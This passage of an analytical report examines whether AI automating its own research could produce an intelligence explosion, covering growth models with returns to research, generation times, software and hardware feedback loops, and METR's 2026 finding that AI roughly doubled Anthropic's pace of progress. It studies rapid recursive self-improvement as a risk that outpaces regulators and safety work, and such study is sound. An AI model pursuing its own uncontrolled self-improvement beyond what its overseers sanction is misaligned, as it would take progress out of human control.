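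Yudkowsky seems right that the old trend would not continue after a change in who does the research. But he conceded that his own causal model gave only vague predictions, so Hanson's complaint still applied. The economists' model that now dominates the debate partly addresses both concerns, because it includes the researchers and the difficulty of the research as quantities that people can at least try to measure.

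### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the basic equation in 1995 to describe how new ideas drive economic growth. Applied to AI software, it is:

- rate of improvement in *A* = constant × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

*A* is the efficiency of AI software. If *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much useful work. *L* is the amount of research labour.

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. In practice, researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. With λ at 0.75, doubling their number raises the rate of progress by only 68%.

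The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate that the same staff can achieve by about 29%.

A research staff of fixed size therefore makes slower and slower percentage progress, and steady progress requires a growing staff. If the staff grows at a constant rate, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research effort. For example, if *r* is 1.5 and the staff doubles every two years, efficiency doubles every 16 months. Researchers can thus hope to estimate *r* by comparing how fast research effort and its results have grown in the past.

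Now suppose that AI systems do all of the research. The amount of labour then depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by *A*. With the stock of chips fixed, *L* is simply proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes:

- rate of improvement in *A* = constant × *A*^(1+λ−β)
- percentage growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency now affects the pace of progress in two ways. It doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the pace by 2^λ, and it uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* is above 1.

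Sources define *r* differently. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, whereas Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, as this report does. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.25 by Ord's definition and 1.5 by the one used here.

Cunningham and colleagues derive the same threshold with a method that also covers partial automation. They calculate the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1%, adding up every path through which this happens. The model above has two paths. Past discoveries contribute 1−β, and extra AI labour contributes λ when AI does all the research. With the same numbers as before, the total is 0.5 plus 0.75, or 1.25. Progress accelerates on its own if the total is above 1. AI labour contributes less when AI does only part of the research, but with these numbers any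 contribution above 0.5 would be enough. So acceleration could begin before full automation, though with other numbers even full automation might not produce it. The economists roughly estimate that the loop was still too weak in September 2026.

The weakest assumption in this model is probably that labour is proportional to *A*. It holds quite well if better software makes AI systems cheaper to run, because a company can then run more of them. But software research also makes it cheaper to train a system of a given ability, and developers use the savings to train a more capable system, which gives them better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in line with such gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

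A model that counts researchers without accounting for their ability could understate or overstate the feedback. Yudkowsky argued that better minds are worth more than additional ones, since no number of chimpanzees can match one human at intellectual work. If he is right, the model understates the feedback. But a new training method might halve the cost of an AI system without making it noticeably better at research, in which case the model overstates the feedback.

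### A worked example

Suppose software efficiency is doubling every four months at the moment of full automation, and β is 0.5. These numbers and the three values of λ in the table are illustrative assumptions, not estimates. The last two columns show where each case stands after 20.8 months.

| λ | *r* (λ/β) | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Pace of progress | Software efficiency |
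|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 84% | 10 times the starting pace | 10,000 times the starting level |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | Unchanged | 37 times |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 107% | 74% of the starting pace | 22 times |

With λ at 0.75, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 21 months, so what once took a year takes about five weeks. With λ at 0.5, the pace stays constant. With λ at 0.4, it halves in just under five years and halves again after nearly ten more, but progress never stops because the equation has no ceiling. Modest differences in how well researchers work in parallel can therefore determine whether progress accelerates explosively or gradually slows. For the first year or so, noisy data would make it hard to distinguish a λ of 0.5 from a λ of 0.4.

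The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.15 and β is 0.1, *r* is again 1.5, but the pace takes more than eight and a half years to rise tenfold. By then, efficiency must have improved by a factor of 10^20. Nobody knows whether software has that much room for improvement, and the model would very likely break down first. Even the top row of the table requires a ten-thousandfold gain in efficiency. Chan and colleagues put very uncertain estimates from historical data into the same equation and get a tenfold rise in about a year and a half.

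The example also leaves out the jump that full automation might cause on its first day. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce from tokens, the word fragments a language model produces. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and in one set of tests models produced about 500,000 on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million given the uncertainty. This assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than today's.

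The equation gives an implausible result for a sudden, huge increase in researchers. If a company went from 2,000 to 20 million overnight, and λ were 0.75, progress would be a thousand times faster according to the equation. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, and that the models may not apply to enormous workforces. The new researchers would also have to share the same chips for their experiments. Some initial speed-up still seems likely. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, name it as one of three factors that set the course of an explosion, along with the returns to later research and the distance to the limits of efficiency. Their model gives about a 60% chance that a software-driven explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one.

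### Why the curve need not reach infinity

In the top row of the table, efficiency is doubling every 12 days at 20.8 months, and the equation gives an infinite value at about 23 months. Economists call such a curve hyperbolic, and until recently many models treated all faster-than-exponential growth as hyperbolic. In August 2026 Ord showed that this comes from how people set up the equations.

One reason is the choice of formula. Raising *A* to a power is convenient, but other formulas give growth in between. Suppose *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as *A* grows because they learn from one another. If that benefit rises with the logarithm of *A*, the percentage growth rate keeps climbing, but *A* is still finite at every date. Ord considers this a narrow case that a little duplicated work could easily undo.

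His more important correction is that feedback happens in steps, while the equations treat it as continuous, as though every small improvement immediately helped with the next. Somebody or something has to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to its successor. A finite number of steps, each giving a finite improvement, produces a finite total, however large the improvements are. To reach infinity by a certain date, the loop would have to repeat infinitely many times before then.

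Ord calls the time for one round of the loop the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If the rounds take a year, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. If they take a year, then a half, a third, a quarter, and so on, the total time grows without limit and the curve never becomes vertical. A vertical asymptote therefore requires that the generation time shrink towards zero quickly enough. The gains from each round matter much less, and can even get smaller each time, as long as their sum has no upper bound.

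The time between generations of AI systems is unlikely to get anywhere near zero. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AI systems that keep making their own training faster, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. According to Ord, they did not suggest that this could go on indefinitely, and he expects training time to reach some minimum.

To see how a minimum round time affects growth, suppose that each round improves the software by 20%. The first round takes 13 weeks, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into 130 weeks. If no round can take less than a week, the loop reaches that minimum after 25 rounds, at about week 120, when the software is about 95 times as efficient as at the start. From then on, it improves by 20% a week. The doubling time has fallen from about 49 weeks to less than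 four and now stays constant, so growth is exponential again, but much faster. Ord thinks an explosion could well follow this pattern: a slow exponential driven by humans, a period of acceleration, a fast exponential driven by machines, and finally a plateau.

The same reasoning raises a problem for the top row of the table, where efficiency doubles every 12 days. A three-month training run would span more than seven doublings, so if every improvement had to wait for a new model, each model would have to be about 180 times as efficient as the one before. The pace is more believable if most gains come from changes that need no long training run, such as further training of an existing model or better software around it. But gains from such changes may run out sooner, as Ord expects of improvements to the software around an unchanged model.

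An explosion is still possible and could still be harmful. This report defines one as years of progress in months, and the example with a one-week minimum easily meets that definition. Ord himself points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

Ord's analysis makes an explosion harder to recognise from data. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This looks like the start of a hyperbola, but if the pattern continued, the measure would never become infinite. Growth over a limited period can count as evidence but cannot settle the question, because the outcome depends on how the curve continues. For this reason, he suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times.

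Some measures can reach infinity without a dramatic change in the system being measured. For example, as a system's reliability approaches 100%, the average time between its mistakes grows without limit. METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of task that a model can complete, behaves similarly. According to Ord, an infinite horizon would mean only that the system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It might still be worse than a human at learning from experience or having original ideas.

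### Three loops

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, which run through software, chip technology and chip production.

| Loop | What AI improves | Time for one round | What finally limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and code | From seconds to months | The least computing that a task can require |
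| Chip technology | The computing power of each chip | Years, or decades for a new manufacturing method | The physics of computation |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years, while people build factories | Energy and materials |

The software loop is the fastest, but its rounds vary in length. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, while a better way of training models from scratch takes months to produce a better model. The software loop's limits are the hardest to estimate. A researcher's job must require some minimum amount of computing, but nobody knows how far above that minimum today's systems are. The best possible neural network might also be much worse than the best possible program of some other kind.

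Solomonoff wrote about the chip technology loop in 1985. Yudkowsky notes that Intel's spending on research and factories has grown exponentially, and that the computing power of its chips has grown even faster. In the growth model, this suggests returns above 1. But generation times can be long. Today's most advanced chips are made by printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and Ord estimates that designing a successor to this method would take decades. AI might shorten this considerably, but engineers would still have to build and test the equipment.

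Human thought is much slower than physics allows. Yudkowsky calculates that nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and that each operation in the brain uses about a million times the minimum energy that physics requires at room temperature. He concludes that a mind could in principle run a million times faster than a human one, completing a year's thinking in 31 seconds. His calculation does not show that anyone can build such a machine from silicon.

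In the chip production loop, AI designs and eventually operates the factories, mines and power stations that supply more chips. This loop depends most on the physical world, and it could hardly be completed without capable robots. Its final limits are far off. The solar system has only one star to supply energy, and Ord notes that expansion beyond the solar system would be slow, since even at a constant speed the volume within reach grows only with the cube of time.

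*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a 2025 companion note by the same three authors, examines whether each loop would accelerate. They call it a rough research note and are less confident in its conclusions. But the loops also help one another. In the growth model, the size of the AI workforce depends on computing power as well as software, so more or better chips raise *L* just as better software does. In the bottom row of the table, λ is 0.4 and progress fades. If every doubling of software efficiency also brought a quarter of a doubling in computing power, the pace would instead hold steady, and with any more than that, progress would accelerate. A software loop too weak to accelerate on its own might therefore do so in combination with the others.

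That help would arrive years later, after a software-driven explosion had either happened or faded. The hardware loops could still cause a slower explosion, which would involve chip makers, power companies and builders in several countries. A software-driven explosion, by contrast, could happen inside one company's existing data centres, with few outsiders aware that it had begun.

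## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Staff of METR, the evaluation group, looked for such a loop at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, working inside the company to find out how much AI was accelerating its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the job took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

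METR published its findings on 5 November. Its team had held about fifteen interviews with staff and seen data on training runs, computing power and staff numbers, test scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so the public saw much less. METR could give its overall conclusions, but it admits that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also allowed several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

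The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing this alongside evidence it could not publish, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project held this view.

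METR had thought such a result unlikely. Improvements get harder to find, and progress has long depended on more computing power, so a clear acceleration should have required an unusually large increase in some other input. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

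METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. Other causes probably mattered a good deal when the pace first picked up in late 2025. One may be reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises on tasks. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) gives it as an example of the same research effort producing more progress.

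Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, but saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. METR also found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

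### How firm is the figure?

METR repeated its calculation with other methods and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which would mean about 17 months of progress in a year. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to standard tests less than its rivals do.

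The result also depends on new models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 in Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 because METR added these models.

Mowshowitz concedes that, judging by the released models alone, Anthropic's scores might have jumped once, when it introduced a larger family of models called Mythos in the spring of 2026, and otherwise kept to the old pace. A single jump of ten points adds to that year's gain but not to the next year's, whereas a steeper slope keeps adding points. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a jump alone. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart and agreed, but found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. That is still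 a marked acceleration, and one year of scores is too little to choose between 1.63 and 1.9.

The acceleration may also be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and may not extend to messier work, as the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR adds that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any speedup measured against it. But METR's estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has at times understated the growth in real-world effects.

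### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. The version in force since July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes, or expects, overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
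- The cause is plausibly AI's automation of research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic published a Risk Report covering its models as of 15 July. The report said AI had sped up development significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private version, which METR read, was more tentative. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

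METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it left out the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

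Measurements of this kind cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, so describing the result as "not yet by a factor of 2" instead of "about 2" only makes it sound more reassuring.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted text. She compared the public findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

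Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the published numbers do not establish it. METR's best estimate is almost exactly at the policy's threshold. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR may also have used a slow period for comparison, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate. However, the policy requires only that Anthropic expect a doubling and that AI be a plausible cause, which supports her reading.

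Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to METR on the day of publication, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, but promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis of the pace and of where it stood against its policy.

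### From faster researchers to faster research

In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system, employees who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had reported half that figure, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over in full to the company.

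A twelvefold gain for researchers could still be consistent with a doubled pace of progress. Cotra first supposes that computing power and better algorithms each contributed half of the old pace. If computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. To allow for other splits, and for causes other than AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

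Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so research output rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then need to do four to nine times as much work to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so this multiple has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She estimates that it is now perhaps ten, with wide uncertainty, and notes that this is close to what the staff report.

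The match is less impressive than it looks, because her answer depends heavily on labour's assumed share of research output. If that share were two-thirds instead of half, tripling output would take about five times as much labour. If it were one-third, it would take 27 times as much. Her reasoning shows that a doubled pace requires a large gain for researchers, but it cannot confirm that the gain is twelvefold.

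Self-reports have other problems. In a survey of AI users published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. This may be because people use AI for many small jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a claim that AI was worth as much as having every employee do four hours' work in one, including meetings and thinking, and considers that very unlikely.

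In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models. In all of them, he found that coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision) had alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He assumed that each line of new code was as good and as concise as the old, which is open to question, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him. His result, if right, supports a substantial gain but falls far short of establishing the figure of 12.

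### Counting automated work

Companies also measure how much of the research AI does. Anthropic published its main figure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Its August Risk Report included a test of whether models could substitute for its researchers, and Mowshowitz relays the results in *Anthropic Risk Report*. OpenAI announced a milestone in *Research acceleration* that September, and Help Net Security reported how often OpenAI's agents still needed help.

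| Measure | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" (Anthropic) | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people supervised the work |
| Test of substituting for researchers (Anthropic) | 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5, 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2 | The score fell between the first two models before it rose |
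| "Automated research intern" (OpenAI) | Achieved by September 2026, according to OpenAI | Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention |

The 26% figure stands out most because the share was close to zero six months earlier. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

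But AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to help with the work that people lead, which fits METR's finding that assistance has mattered more than autonomy so far.

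### Tests and real work

Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, thinks much of the debate relies on the wrong data. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, favour tasks with a clear right answer that a machine can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts based on such tests with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply.

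He also finds that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicts. It also fell behind AI 2027, a well-known scenario of runaway progress published in 2025.

Naam makes a strong case against treating a trend in test scores as a forecast of what AI can do at work. His evidence is less relevant to METR's finding. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Growth can be slower than in the AI 2027 scenario and still be fast. AI can also speed up a researcher without completing long tasks alone, for example by writing the code for an experiment that a person designed.

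Epoch's public index shows little sign of a recent acceleration either. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's pace could still have doubled, because the index tracks the best score from any company and leaves out unreleased models. But if the acceleration is real and lasts, it should eventually appear in the index as Anthropic releases those models.

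Revenue may be a better guide, since customers pay for real usefulness, but faster revenue growth doesn't necessarily show that AI progress has sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total would have increased the combined growth rate even if neither company had sped up.

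Better tests may not soon settle whether AI is speeding up its own development. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

The feedback loop depends most on whether AI is getting better at AI research, even if its broader usefulness lags. But Cunningham and colleagues explain that narrow progress could also weaken the loop. AI might become excellent at optimising whatever it can easily score, such as the speed of code, without getting better at other kinds of algorithmic improvement, which would then hold back the whole process. Naam's complaint that benchmarks leave out messy tasks therefore applies inside the laboratory too, because choosing a research direction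 is one of those tasks.

### Why a doubled pace is not yet an explosion

An explosion, as defined here, compresses years of progress into months. At double the old pace, four years' progress still takes two years. That is a large change for anyone who has to regulate AI or make it safe, but it is not an explosion if the pace stays at that level.

The doubling also happened while Anthropic was adding staff and computing power. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause, but compute was still growing, so the doubling does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

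In September 2026, two months before METR's findings, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop would have to be for that. By their estimate, each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. A smaller gain would not make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

They roughly estimated, from reported gains among AI engineers, that each point had added about 9% to research productivity since coding agents launched. Because the gains compound, 9% a point multiplies productivity by 3.3 over 14 points, about one year's rise in the public index, while 15% a point multiplies it by 7. The economists stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also see evidence that the return has been increasing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

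METR's finding is compatible with this estimate. A loop below the threshold still adds to progress, and if staff and chips keep growing, it can push the pace well above its old level. The finding makes it harder to believe that the loop is negligible. But showing that the loop has crossed the threshold would require knowing how much research productivity rose for each point on the index, and the published evidence is too crude for that.

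The staff polls illustrate the difficulty. Self-reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the October model. That works out to 15% per point if the index rose by five points over that period, but only 9% if it rose by eight. According to dprkay, Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year on METR's chart, so a five-point rise would take nine weeks and an eight-point rise fourteen. Polls that METR calls very weak evidence cannot settle a question that depends on a difference of five weeks, even if a point on Anthropic's index equals a point on Epoch's.

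Davidson, who has done much of the modelling of software-driven explosions, separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's work. He now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner, because AI is already better at it than he had realised and is improving faster. He is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. To explain why, he divides the loop into three stages:

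1. *Better AI supplies more research labour.* This stage looks much stronger than he had thought, since a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in useful labour.
2. *More labour produces more research.* Here he has changed his mind only slightly. Progress has doubled without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments, which refutes the most pessimistic views, but a shortage could still appear later. Some new algorithms may also work only at ever larger scales of training.
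3. *More research produces better AI.* This stage looks a little stronger, because part of the recent speed-up came from progress being easier than expected.

Cotra argues that if each gain in capability speeds up the researchers again, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR also sees a substantial risk that further gains will accelerate progress again. But the central published result compares only two rates, one before October 2025 and one after, so it shows only that the pace rose once. The published evidence that the pace keeps rising, as compounding would require, is much weaker.

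The time between generations of AI could provide some of the missing evidence. Three of Anthropic's internal models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express. If each had done much of the work on the next, a round of AI-driven improvement would already take only a month or two. But the models may be more closely related than successive generations. Dprkay infers from their dates that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 are variants of models Anthropic has released, built on the same initial training. Variants of one model can appear in quick succession even if none of them helped design the others.

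## What could prevent or limit an explosion?

A loop that has sped up once may speed up again, or it may meet an obstacle. The most likely obstacles are practical: good ideas become scarce, experiments need chips, some tasks are hard to automate, and training takes time. A few critics go further and doubt that intelligence is the kind of thing that can explode.

### Harder ideas

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. This is the same Jones whose growth model is described earlier. For decades, engineers doubled the number of components on a chip about every two years, but by the end of the period studied, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Agriculture and drug development show the same pattern.

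The loop also supplies more researchers, so the growing difficulty of finding ideas does not refute the explosion argument, although sceptics sometimes treat it as if it did. Over about four decades, chip density doubled some twenty times while the research workforce doubled a little over four times. That gives an *r* of nearly 5, well above the threshold of 1, in an industry that economists use to show that ideas get harder to find. For the American economy as a whole, the same paper's estimates imply an *r* of about a third. An explosion therefore depends on how quickly AI research gets harder. Chan and colleagues add that the paper measured research effort in money, which buys equipment as well as people, so *r* for people alone would be lower.

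The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas examined AI itself in November 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that they found AI progress had accelerated, but each unit of progress had cost more than the last. Using an economic model of the loop, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

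The cost of training the most advanced language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to an Epoch estimate in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. But Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a *fixed* level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The first trend makes the next discovery more expensive, while the second lets a company run far more AI researchers of a given quality on the same budget. Better software explains only part of the fall, since cheaper chips and price competition also contributed. Garicano and Imas have good evidence that rising research costs slow AI progress, but a rising price per discovery cannot show that this effect is stronger than the forces speeding progress up.

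Ho and Whitfill (2025) tried to compare the two in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. They estimated *r* for three subfields of AI research, measuring labour by the number of people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration after full automation. But the 90% ranges are much wider, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last is entirely above 1.

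Chan and colleagues averaged these central estimates, which gave 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. They used the averages to get their tenfold rise in about a year and a half, assuming that nothing else slows progress. The λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace, when duplicated work should make it less than double. With the same *r* but a λ of 0.75, the tenfold rise would take about two and a half years, and software would have to become some 60,000 times as efficient in that time, instead of about 370 times.

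The estimates of *r* may be off. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler method, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so the return is exactly 1. Other published figures for efficiency growth give quite different returns, even if research effort still triples.

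| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 paper by Karthik Tadepalli, reaches a similarly balanced result, with a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. In his model, greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, and greater efficiency lets it get more done on the tasks it already handles. Both must improve fast enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, because neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is right at the threshold. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains alone accounts for 45% of the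 uncertainty about the outcome.

Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By the economists' rough figures (9% for each point on the capabilities index, against a required 15%), it would have to be less than twice as strong. Such a large gap between careful analysts suggests that the data are weak. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic makes it hard to argue that diminishing returns cancel out most of the benefit of automation, but whether *r* exceeds 1 remains as uncertain as before.

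### Chips for experiments

The table above includes computing power in research effort. In a software-driven explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow while the supply of chips stayed roughly fixed. The explosion would therefore depend heavily on whether extra researchers could make up for the limited number of experiments those chips could run.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. Call it σ (sigma), let *L* be research labour and *E* the computing power for experiments, and suppose both matter equally at the start. A standard formula is then:

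- research output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *E*. The next table keeps *E* fixed and multiplies the labour.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, is 0.5, a shortage of chips soon holds up even a large number of AI researchers, whereas if σ is 2, they can find better ways to use the chips they have.

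Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers during that time. If companies responded by shifting heavily towards chips, the two inputs are good substitutes. The basic version of the model gives a σ of about 2.6, which would allow an explosion.

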